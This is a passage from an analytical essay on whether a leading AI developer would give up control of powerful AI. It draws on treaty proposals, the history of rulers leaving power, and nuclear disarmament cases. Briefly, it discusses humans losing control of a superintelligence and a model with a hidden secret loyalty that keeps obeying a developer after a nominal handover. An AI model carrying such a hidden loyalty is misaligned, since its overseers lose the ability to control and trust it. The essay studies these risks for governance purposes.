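Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a thousandth of the amount at which MacAskill's treaty would start to require permission, and less than developers used to train some models already on sale in 2025.

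Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not reach the forbidden level quickly.

The draft also bans some AI research. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After five more years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require any monitoring. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limits last.

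Members would start with sanctions against a country that broke the rules. If those failed, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders might be unwilling to go that far, in which case the threat would deter nobody. It also suggests that leaders worried enough to stop their own country's AI would probably be willing to stop another country's.

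Scher and colleagues mainly worry that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. They also argue that if a company built one that did obey, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would monitor the most capable systems, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad.

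The bill's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might include some models already on sale. The version they unveiled on 23 September covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions also cover any AI that could disempower humanity.

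The bill has little chance in the present Congress, though the general idea is more popular. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a ban in only one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

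### Who would control the enforcers

A ban strong enough to work would give somebody a lot of power. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a council whose only initial members are the United States and China would govern the coalition. Each could veto any decision, and together they could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. They would receive all the inspection reports and decide which other countries could join the council. Other countries could make suggestions but could not outvote them. Inside each country, officials would monitor data centres and keep track of AI researchers.

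Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course carries a much greater risk of dictatorship. Their argument is good because the enforcers would not have a superintelligence either, so they would still need other people's cooperation.

The danger would grow if one of the enforcers later broke the agreement. Most of the chips would still exist, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might be able to build a superintelligence before others could stop it. A withdrawing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but other countries would find it very hard to make the United States or China do so. Those countries would also have little AI of their own to respond with, because they would have obeyed the same limits.

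A ban may also only postpone the question of who should have control. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals for limits expect them to end at some point, because AI could bring large benefits. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the limits might end after years of successful safety research and the creation of a single, globally monitored AI project. Its members would then face the same problems of votes and physical control as the members of MacAskill's project.

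### What the leading developer would give up

Each of these plans would require a leading developer to give up something it has or hopes to have. It would give up least under Bostrom's plan, since its founders could sell most of the company and keep most of the votes. This makes the plan easy to accept, but also means it might not prevent sole control at all. Under MacAskill's plan, the company would become a contractor that could no longer own its most advanced models or train them elsewhere, though it would get much larger training runs at public expense. Under wide access, it could no longer buy up or shut out its rivals, and it might lose exclusive control of its weights. A ban would end its prospect of having powerful AI, but could let it keep its existing products.

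A company might agree because its government gave it no choice, or because it feared a rival would win. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if others stopped too, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Such statements are easy to make, but they are what one would expect from people in a trust dilemma. Some employees have gone further, with the Los Angeles Times reporting that a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind have publicly supported the Sanders bill.

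Companies have most reason to agree to a joint project while the race is close. Suppose three companies are equally likely to win a prize worth 90, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves them all with nothing. Racing is then worth 24 to each of them. If a joint project would reduce the chance of disaster to 5%, an equal share in it is worth 28.5, and all three should join. But if one company's chance of winning rises to 60%, racing is worth 43.2 to it, and it will want just over half of the joint project.

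Governments may not be ready to act while the companies are still evenly matched. MacAskill thinks the United States is more likely to join an international project if its leaders believe AI could soon start to improve extremely fast. The clearest evidence of that might be one company already pulling ahead of the others.

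## Whether rulers have stepped down by choice

A company that had pulled ahead in AI would have to decide whether to give up power it already held, and heads of state have faced that decision many times. Examples such as George Washington retiring to his farm are well known partly because they are unusual, so counts of ordinary cases are a better guide to how often rulers leave willingly.

### How often rulers gave way on purpose

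*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examines 270 episodes between 1800 and 2015 in which a country became democratic or moved a long way towards it. Treisman used more than 2,000 sources, including memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables, to judge whether each ruler chose the change or brought it about by mistake. A mistake means passing up a feasible option that would have served the ruler better. On average across eight definitions of democratisation, 23% of the episodes were deliberate and 74% followed at least one mistake. In the remaining 3%, rulers fell without making a clear mistake.

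Even the 23% includes rulers under heavy pressure, since about two thirds of the deliberate changes had causes outside the standard theories, such as foreign occupation. In one of those theories, developed by Acemoglu and James Robinson, a frightened elite gives the poor the vote to make its promise to share wealth believable. That would be an encouraging answer to the commitment problem, but the theory fitted only about 5% of the episodes, most clearly South Africa's in 1994.

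One person made these judgements, although a research assistant who separately classified 14 of the episodes agreed with him on 13. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only countries that democratised. It leaves out every ruler who kept power, so the chance that an undemocratic ruler will choose to give up power must be well below 23%.

The most common mistake, in 26% of episodes, was to alienate the army or the security services. Rulers mishandled an election or referendum in 22% of episodes, and used violence that turned more people against them in 22%. In Guatemala in 1944, government candidates were credited with about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator. A ruler advised by a powerful AI would probably make fewer such mistakes, and one with robot soldiers would have no officers who might rebel. Herd expects accurate information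 to make a secure ruler kinder, but it would also help an unkind ruler stay in power.

Presidential term limits offer a closer comparison with a developer's promise. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed 234 expiring presidential terms in 106 countries from 2000 to August 2018. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, and about two thirds of these succeeded. They also report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, and about half did outside the strongest democracies. (Sixty is only a quarter of 234, so these shares must rest on a narrower count.)

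Most of the presidents tried to amend the constitution, while others wrote a new one and restarted their term count, or got judges to reinterpret the old one. None simply ignored it. Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped an attempt, and courts helped in 30% of the successful ones. Popular resistance caused most of the failures, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the legislature. Leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts, so having been democratically elected was a poor guarantee that a leader would step down willingly.

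All 16 attempts to abolish a presidential term limit succeeded, probably because only very powerful presidents tried it. Paul Kagame of Rwanda won a more limited extension of his time in office. He was popular after years of growth and stability, and might have retired in honour. In 2015, 3.6 million people signed petitions for him to stay, and 98.9% of voters then approved the change. Kagame accepted with a show of reluctance, saying he didn't think the country needed "an eternal leader". Even if the vote exaggerated his support, he chose to stay when he was about as secure as presidents get.

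Leaving on time doesn't prove that a leader was willing to leave. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but had not tried because he knew he would fail.

Six presidents tried to keep control through a successor they expected to obey them. Vladimir Putin succeeded with Dmitry Medvedev, but four of the six failed. An AI with a secret loyalty would obey much more reliably than a human successor. A developer could hand such a model to a new board, win praise for doing so, and continue to direct the model.

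### What happens to leaders afterwards

Some rulers stay because leaving is dangerous. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) recorded what happened to 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003 in the year after they lost office. Of those who left under their country's normal rules, 8% suffered exile, prison or death. Of those removed by a coup, a revolt or a foreign army, 80% did, including 18% who died.

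These figures give a rough idea of when a ruler who cared only about personal safety should retire. Suppose the ruler will die peacefully in office unless overthrown. Retiring carries an 8% risk and being overthrown carries an 80% risk, so the ruler should retire if the chance of an overthrow is above 10%. A ruler with many victims might face a 40% risk in retirement, and should then stay unless an overthrow is more likely than not. Powerful AI would make staying safer for both rulers by making an overthrow less likely. But the 8% comes largely from leaders who had done nothing their successors wanted to punish, so it is probably too low for a typical dictator.

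Debs (2010) models another danger, that successors may kill a former leader as a precaution because the leader can still organise violence and can't credibly promise not to. The danger grows with the leader's capacity for violence. Someone who gave up a powerful AI but knew how to build another, or might have kept a copy, would frighten the new holder for the same reason.

The danger also depends on who takes over. Debs's later article, *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?*, argues that military dictatorships tend to become democracies sooner than other dictatorships because retired generals have less to fear from an elected government, where skill at violence matters less, than from another dictator. By the same reasoning, the five would be safer handing power to a government that many people could vote out than to a rival who had to worry about their return.

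*Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) reports that leaders responsible for mass atrocities used to go into exile about as often as other leaders did. Now that courts pursue such crimes across borders, these leaders have reason to fear that exile will end in prison. Prosecution is good for justice, but it gives them a stronger reason to stay in power.

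### Rules written by the people leaving

A departing ruler can try to write protections into the next government's constitution. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 54 of them, the new democracy kept a constitution from the period of dictatorship, and in 5 of those (9%) the last dictator suffered exile, prison or death within a year. The same happened in 14 of the other 59 transitions (24%). The gap was at least as large after accounting for differences in national income, civil war and how the dictator had taken power.

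They give several reasons why a new government might leave such rules alone. Its supporters would have to agree on replacements. The army and the old elite can rally around a written text when someone threatens it. And a government that ignores one part of the constitution makes it easier for others to ignore the rest.

Dictators strong enough to leave a constitution behind may have been able to protect themselves without one. Albertus and Menaldo try to correct for this statistically, but the possibility is hard to rule out. Their list of dictators is also broad enough to include William Gladstone, because Britain did not yet meet their definition of democracy when he left office as prime minister in 1885.

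A model specification could protect former holders in a similar way, for example by forbidding the AI to help anyone imprison them without a trial. But former holders could rely on this protection only if changing the specification required the consent of people they trusted.

Such bargains are common. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, count inherited constitutions in 37 of 77 democratic transitions between 1946 and 2004. These bargains can also leave the old rulers too strong. Fearon's main example, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Understanding Elite-Led Democratization and their Limitations*, is Myanmar, where the elected party could pass laws but could not carry them out in the areas the army controlled. In February 2021 the army arrested the party's leaders and took back the rest of the government. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in line with Meng's earlier model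 of leaders and insiders, argue that a deal shares power only if it includes a way to enforce it, and in Myanmar the army held the means of enforcement.

### Ruling parties that expected to win

Some rulers accept democracy because they think they will do well under it. Slater and Wong point out in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that some of the strongest authoritarian parties in Asia embraced free elections. These parties meant to stay in power, which they could still do under democracy by winning fair elections. An essay version in The American Prospect (2012) gives the examples of Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia, where ruling parties introduced democracy without giving up power.

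Ruling parties that were confident enough to hold elections still risked losing power. Taiwan's Kuomintang won the island's first direct presidential election in 1996, then lost the presidency in 2000 and handed it over. But less confident parties might never have held elections. Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022) quotes the political scientist Michael Miller, who argues that democratisation is most likely when it will shift power the least.

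Dixon and Landau (2020) apply similar reasoning to individual presidents in *Constitutional End Games*. They think would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a term limit if it lets them run again after a break. The break gives other politicians time to build support, which makes it harder for a returning president to dominate. An AI developer might likewise accept a temporary transfer more readily than a permanent one. But unlike a rival party, which can grow during a few years in government, a board that borrowed the developer's model for a few years might have no power of its own when it gave the model back.

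These cases suggest that a developer might share control willingly, but mainly when it expects to lose little. The five might agree to an election for the board that directs their model if they were confident of winning. Outsiders would then need to know whether the five could lose, and whether they would have to leave if they did.

### Sulla, Washington and Pinochet

Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and became dictator of Rome with no fixed term. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward and confiscated their property. He rewrote the laws to strengthen the Senate and weaken the tribunes, who could block its decisions on behalf of ordinary citizens. By 79 BC he had given up all his offices and retired to the country, where he died in 78 BC.

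Nobody in Italy was in a good position to force Sulla out. His leading opponents were dead, apart from a rebel general in Spain, and staying in power had few drawbacks beyond the work and some risk of assassination. Ancient writers suggest that he was tired of power, and he may also have finished what he set out to do. But he left under very favorable conditions. He kept his fortune, and the Senate that took over was full of his supporters. Tens of thousands of his former soldiers lived on land he had given them, much of it confiscated, so they had their own reasons to defend him and his laws.

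Sulla is therefore the best evidence that someone with almost unlimited power might give it up, though he handed it to his own side. His arrangements did not last long. In 70 BC Pompey and Crassus, who had both fought for him, restored the powers he had taken from the tribunes, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

Washington gave up less power than Sulla did. He commanded the American army in the war against Britain, but he never ruled the country, and Congress had appointed him. When he returned his commission on 23 December 1783, the war was over and most of his soldiers had gone home. Congress was too weak to stop a determined general, and had fled Philadelphia that June to escape a few hundred mutinous soldiers. But the thirteen states had their own governments and militias, and Washington would have had to fight them using soldiers who had gone unpaid for months. He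 had committed no crimes that his successors could punish, and he went home to a large estate with a reputation that got him elected president in 1789.

George Washington passed up opportunities to take or keep power. In March 1783, officers at Newburgh, New York, discussed defying Congress over their pay, and Washington persuaded them not to. His departure from the presidency in 1797 is probably better evidence of his character, because no law limited him to two terms and he could very likely have won a third. Even then, he was giving up an office that others could take from him at the next election.

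Augusto Pinochet, who seized power in Chile in 1973, did not intend to leave. His own constitution required a referendum in 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years. According to Treisman, Pinochet was certain he would win, and his team thought the best defence was to make fraud impossible. He lost, with about 56% voting against him. Other military commanders in the ruling junta later said that he had demanded a state of emergency and they had refused. They could resist because he could not use the armed forces without them.

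Pinochet left the presidency in 1990 under rules he had largely written. Albertus and Menaldo note that these rules gave members of the old regime Senate seats, tilted the electoral system in its favour, and let the military choose its own commander. He commanded the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life. That October, British police arrested him in London at Spain's request. Britain held him for more than 16 months before sending him home as unfit for trial, and Chilean judges pursued him until he died in 2006 without a conviction. Albertus and Menaldo count him as unpunished because they look only at the first year after he left the presidency. The protection he had arranged worked in Chile while he commanded the army, but weakened after he left that post.

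South Africa's National Party gave up power more deliberately than Pinochet did, after years of unrest and sanctions. The constitution it negotiated in 1993 gave it a place in the government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from losing their jobs. White South Africans lost political control but kept most of their property. The five could make a similar bargain by keeping their shares in the company and giving up the weights, the compute and the right to retrain.

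### Conditions for leaving, and how AI would change them

Four conditions recur in these studies and cases. No ruler needed all of them, since Sulla hardly depended on anyone who opposed him.

| Condition | Effect of powerful AI | How people might rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler will be safe after leaving | Makes a former holder look more dangerous to successors | Immunity that several independent parties can enforce, and proof that no copies remain |
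| The ruler depends on people who can refuse | Largely removes it, by replacing soldiers, officials and staff | Put chips, keys or permits in other hands while the developer still needs outsiders |
| The ruler expects to do well under the new rules | Weakens it, because control of the AI may be worth more than any later position | Shares, public honour and a vote on a joint board |
| An institution is ready to take over | Weakens it, because existing bodies may be too slow or too easy to overpower | Name the recipient early and give it expert staff and its own compute |

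Dependence on others is the hardest of these to replace. Pinochet would probably have had his state of emergency if he had not needed the support of the Chilean junta. A developer that no longer needed its staff or suppliers would have no equivalent check on its power.

Safety is easier to offer, especially to a developer that has harmed nobody. But people who had given up power could not easily enforce a promise of immunity, and Pinochet's arrest abroad suggests that they would want that promise from several countries.

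An institution that is given power has to be strong enough to keep it. Congress survived in 1783 partly because the states had power of their own. The Roman Senate had regained its authority only because Sulla restored it, and it soon lost control to other generals. If the five handed their model to a new international board with no computers or engineers, the board would have to hire the five to run the model.

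### Past rulers were never fully secure

An important objection to this evidence is that every past ruler was vulnerable. Even Sulla could have been assassinated, and even Kagame needed an army. Someone with a decisive lead in AI might not need anyone, so judging by past rulers could lead us to underestimate or overestimate their willingness to give up power.

People who think secure power improves its holder can argue that past rulers clung to power out of fear. Goemans's earlier work on the First World War offers some support for this. He found that German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards. Leaders who didn't fear prison or death might have made peace sooner, and a ruler without that fear might also retire sooner.

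The opposite argument is that many rulers left only because they could not stay. Rawlings knew he would fail if he tried to keep power, and Pinochet's colleagues would not help him keep it. If powerful AI had removed those obstacles, both might have remained in office.

The second argument seems stronger, because powerful AI would make rulers safer while they hold power but not after they give it up. The evidence suggests that rulers are more willing to leave when they will be safe afterwards, and less willing when nobody can remove them. But Sulla gave up power when hardly anyone could have removed him, and we know of too few people in his position to say how unusual he was.

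Rulers who never leave voluntarily still die eventually, and their successors may not preserve their system. In Goemans's data, 177 leaders lost office through death or ill health. Francisco Franco ruled Spain as dictator until his death in 1975, and the men he had trusted to preserve his system then dismantled it. Treisman finds that in about 8% of his episodes, the regime chose a successor who turned out to be a reformer or too weak to resist reform. An AI could make such reversals rarer too, since a model can keep following a specification after its author has died, unless someone else has the power to change it.

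## Whether states have given up a decisive technology

Unlike a ruler who leaves office, a developer that gave up an AI could keep a copy or build another in secret. So states that have given up a powerful technology, or refused to, are a closer comparison. Three well-documented cases involve nuclear weapons, and a fourth involves the internet's naming system, where much less was at stake.

### The American atomic monopoly

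When the Second World War ended, only the United States had atomic bombs. In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how the world could control the technology. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) recommended that the United States hand its monopoly to an international Atomic Development Authority. (Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report.) The authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could run safer activities, such as power stations, under licence.

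The consultants wanted the authority to spread its plants over several countries, because any country could overpower the guards on its own soil. If one country seized the plants in its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. MacAskill's proposal to keep half of an AI project's compute outside the United States follows the same principle.

They also argued that the monopoly would end anyway, and that the situation would be very different within five to twenty years. They thought sharing scientific theory might speed up a rival's work by a year or so, or not at all. The United States, they argued, could hand over plants and bombs on a schedule and would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. They left the schedule to diplomats, because the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

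The order became one of the main disputes. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version of the plan to a United Nations commission. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order.

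| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Countries set up the authority, which surveys the world's uranium | Countries sign a ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | The authority has free access from the start | A committee works out the methods later |
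| Punishment | Swift penalties that no great power can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own law, and the veto stays |

Each side had good reason to fear the other's plan. The United States regarded the bomb as its main deterrent and was sending its soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. If it disarmed first, it would have no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. The Soviet Union was in fact doing so, under a crash programme that Joseph Stalin had launched in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

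Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process with little harm to itself. Inspections could also have revealed targets for American bombers, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to keep playing. The Soviets also doubted that the new authority would be neutral, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN.

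This problem of who moves first can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose that each side would gain 10 from a completed agreement, but would lose 40 if it gave up its advantage and the other side then backed out. If *q* is the chance that the other side will follow, going first is worthwhile only if

10*q* > 40(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be above 80%. If each side puts the chance at 50%, both will insist that the other go first.

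Taking turns in small steps can help. If going first risked a loss of only 4 at each step, a side would need to be about 29% confident that the other would keep its word, and its confidence would grow each time the other did. But the steps must carry similar risks for both sides. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its uranium was, it could not have taken that information back, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the end.

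The five could hand over their chips a tenth at a time and receive shares and legal immunity in similar instalments. The weights are harder to divide, because anyone with a complete, readable copy has the whole model. If the five insisted on going last, as the United States did, outsiders would have to hold back while the company's lead grew.

A better schedule might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of that year the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Summerscales (2026) reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer called the American plan "a negotiating position, not a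 basis for agreement". Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his.

American officials also disagreed about how long their lead would last. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to last three or four years, and wanted international agreements before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need twenty years, and he opposed giving up the bomb while war remained possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. As with Intelsat, the people who expected the lead to shrink had the strongest reason to share. An AI developer that overestimated its lead might refuse to share control for the same reason as Groves.

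The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union either. Zaidi and Dafoe point to practical reasons, so this is weak evidence that a country with a great advantage will show restraint. The public was tired of war, American planners didn't know where to find many of their targets, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs. Given these limits, its monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

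### South Africa's secret disarmament

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, it had six finished devices and part of a seventh, each designed to contain 50–60 kg of highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990.

No other country had offered anything specific in return. De Klerk later said that the weapons had become unnecessary and an obstacle to foreign relations. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk had also lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC) that same month, and many observers suspect that his government did not want a future ANC government to inherit the bomb. Both explanations could be true, and it's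 hard to know how much each mattered.

South Africa didn't face the problem of who disarms first because it had no nuclear-armed neighbour to exploit its disarmament. It also disarmed in secret. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material that didn't mention weapons.

Inspectors arrived that November and found about 400 kg of weapon-grade uranium, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Six devices would have contained 300–360 kg, so the stock roughly matched six devices and part of a seventh. Inspectors also had to determine whether South Africa had declared everything. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must come out as product or waste, or stay in the equipment, so inspectors could calculate whether any was missing by comparing old operating records with the material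 they found. In their first report, in September 1992, they noted "apparent discrepancies" at two plants, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

Small errors matter in this kind of accounting. Suppose the plants had handled 1,000 kg of uranium-235 (an invented figure) and inspectors could account for it only to within 5%. They could not rule out that 50 kg was missing, roughly enough for one device.

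The ANC pressed for full disclosure before South Africa's first election open to all races. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the weapons, and the IAEA added weapons experts to its team. South Africa had already destroyed many of the programme's records. Destroying them would make it harder for anyone to rebuild the bombs, but it also removed evidence that there had been only six. South African History Online reports that officials gave inspectors thousands of pages of other documents to help them reconstruct the uranium's history. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on safeguards at the IAEA, stress that the checks depended heavily on this cooperation. In August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its weapons.

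By then the ANC was in government, and its ministers had little reason to protect their predecessors' secrets. They might well have revealed a hidden bomb if one had existed. A change of leadership can therefore help outsiders check that a state has disarmed, even though it makes promises about the future less reliable.

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons but kept much of the uranium. It still had about 84 kg in 2015, according to NTI, enough for at least one device of the old design.

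If de Klerk did want to keep the bomb from the ANC, the case is relevant to a developer that expects to lose power to people it distrusts. The five might delete their model to keep it from a new government, which would end their control without giving control to anyone else.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons to Russia, which later invaded it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles with more than 1,800 warheads on its territory, and about 2,600 smaller nuclear weapons, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). This was the third-largest arsenal in the world, but Moscow kept operational control of it. A country that hosted an AI's encrypted weights without the key would be in a similar position.

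*Ukraine's nukeless fate* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and gained full control of the warheads within 12 to 18 months. But Ukraine lacked some of the facilities it needed to maintain them, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine gained control. Ukraine therefore gave up an arsenal it could not yet use, though keeping it might have made Ukraine a nuclear power.

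Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons under pressure. The United States threatened it with isolation, and Russia threatened to cut off its oil and gas. In a 1993 poll, 45.3% of Ukrainians wanted their country to have nuclear weapons and 35% wanted it to disarm.

In return, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations, money for dismantling the missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to threaten or use force against it. They called these promises assurances rather than guarantees because none of them agreed to defend Ukraine. They agreed to consult if questions arose. They also agreed to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons.

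Ukraine's side of the bargain was easy to check. It sent the last warheads to Russia by 1996, and Russia could count them as they arrived. A separate arms treaty let inspectors check the missiles and silos, and Ukraine dismantled the last of its launch systems in 2001, as UNITED24 Media reports. Ukraine could not easily reverse these steps, but Russia could break its promise at any time. It did so in 2014 by annexing Crimea and sending forces into eastern Ukraine, and again in 2022 by launching a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but they did not send troops to fight.

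The promise had lasted almost twenty years, and a different Russian president broke it. This is the type shift problem on a longer timescale. If there were a 3% chance each year that someone willing to break a promise came to power, the chance over twenty years would be

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Former holders of a powerful AI might need protection for even longer, and promises of immunity from several countries might not be enough. Ukraine had promises from three countries, and when one broke its promise, the others had no duty to fight. Former holders would be safer if each country were obliged to protect them and would lose something if it didn't.

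Ukraine may still have made the right choice. Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would have deterred Russia, or whether Ukraine could have survived the isolation it would have faced for keeping them. But anyone asked to give up a powerful AI in return for assurances will know that Ukraine accepted assurances and was later invaded.

### The handover of internet naming

The United States kept a promise to give up control of part of the internet, though the transfer took 18 years. Someone has to maintain the internet's master directory of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, and hand out blocks of numerical addresses. Engineers call this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. A California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), did the work under a contract with the US Commerce Department, whose telecommunications agency, NTIA,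 supervised it.

The government had planned since 1998 to transfer its role to the private sector. In March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to develop a plan with companies, engineers, governments and user groups. NTIA required the plan to keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who relied on it, keep the internet open, and support joint decision-making by these groups. It also said it would not hand its role to another government or an intergovernmental body.

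ICANN submitted the plan in March 2016, and NTIA decided in June that it met the conditions. ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintained the directory, then completed a 90-day test of a parallel system that worked without NTIA. NTIA (2016) said that removing its own role from the system would be the only technical change in the handover. ICANN also changed its bylaws so that internet groups could together remove its directors, much as Myerson's captains can remove a ruler.

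The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* describes critics who feared the plan would let hostile governments or the UN gain influence over the internet. Members of Congress introduced bills to stop or delay the transfer, and opponents asked a federal court in Texas to block it. The court refused. Strickling (2016) announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* that the contract had expired on 1 October 2016.

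The United States gave up relatively little when it handed over its oversight of the internet's central directory. ICANN already ran the directory day to day, and it stayed in California, under American law. Other countries could also have built their own directory if the US government had abused its position, although this would have split the internet. The handover is therefore weak evidence that a government would give up something like a powerful AI.

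The handover to ICANN is more useful as a model of how to prepare a recipient. As in Baruch's plan, the United States would give up control only after a new system was working. But other countries did not have to reveal secrets or disarm while they waited, so they would have lost little if the United States had changed its mind. ICANN also had 18 years of experience by the time it took over. An AI company could give an outside board similar practice by having it make trial decisions about a model for several months before its votes became binding.

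### How AI differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning. Giving up an AI would be harder in several respects than giving up a bomb.

Inspectors in South Africa could count uranium. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out. But copying model weights uses up no material, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The five could hand over the weights, delete them from every known computer and still keep a copy on a hidden drive. Chips are easier to count, so current methods of checking AI rely heavily on them.

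AI also has far more civilian value than the bomb. South Africa's economy lost nothing when the country destroyed its weapons, but the model that gives a company power may also earn most of its income. Barnard and colleagues thought they could separate dangerous nuclear work from safe work, partly because they believed engineers could treat uranium to make it useless for bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe note was not technically possible. Separating dangerous abilities from safe ones in an AI model would be even harder, because the skills that help it repair a bank's software also help it break into that software.

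Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to survive an attack and retaliate. But they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. A developer might therefore want to keep its lead even if it is already safe from attack.

The last difference is that a lead in AI might last only a few months. The American atomic monopoly lasted about four years. South Africa took four and a half years to get from de Klerk's order to the IAEA's confirmation, Ukraine needed about five to send away its warheads, and even the final stage of the IANA transfer took 31 months. If rivals caught up, there would be no sole holder left to persuade. But if AI improved fast enough for a six-month lead to become decisive, negotiators would have about six months, roughly the time Baruch and Gromyko took to reach deadlock.

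## Whether AI developers have kept their promises

No AI company has yet had a decisive lead to give up, but several have made smaller promises about when they would stop competing, stop training or give outsiders access. Their record of keeping these promises is more direct evidence about AI developers than the cases of Sulla and South Africa, though much less was at stake.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

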